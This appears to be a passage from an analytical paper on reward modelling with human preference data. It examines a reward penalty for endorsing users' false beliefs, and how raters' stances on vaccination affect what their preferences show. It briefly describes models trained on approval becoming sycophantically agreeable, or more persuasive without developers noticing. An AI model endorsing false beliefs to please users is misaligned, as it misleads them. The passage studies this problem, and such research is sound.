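Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. This could work for the claim that bleach cures COVID-19, provided the developer can reliably detect when an answer agrees with it. It wouldn't work for the question of whether the state should require vaccination, because the developer would first have to decide which side is wrong.

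### What a choice shows under each view

If raters defend their own side, a supporter's vote for an argument in favour of vaccination over one against it is weak evidence that the argument is good. The same vote from a sceptic is much stronger evidence, because the sceptic voted against their own bias. Choices between two arguments on the same side are also informative, as long as supporters and sceptics notice the same faults.

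If sound judgment of an argument includes prior beliefs, a rater's choice between arguments on opposite sides can show which one seems more credible to someone with that rater's beliefs. The choice may also be evidence about the issue itself, if those beliefs rest on good information. But a developer who already knows that most raters support vaccination learns little more when they choose the argument for it.

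If annotators' stance affects their ratings of arguments more than it affects how much the arguments persuade them, preference data can predict what people will approve of, but not what will persuade them. Training a model on approval may therefore make it more agreeable but no more persuasive, or may make it more persuasive without the developer noticing.

If quality differs from reader to reader, the data can support claims such as "sceptics prefer the mother's testimony", but not the claim that it is the better argument for everyone. A single reward model would then be the wrong tool, even with a perfectly balanced panel of raters. A separate model for each camp would be better, although people in the same camp may still prefer different arguments.
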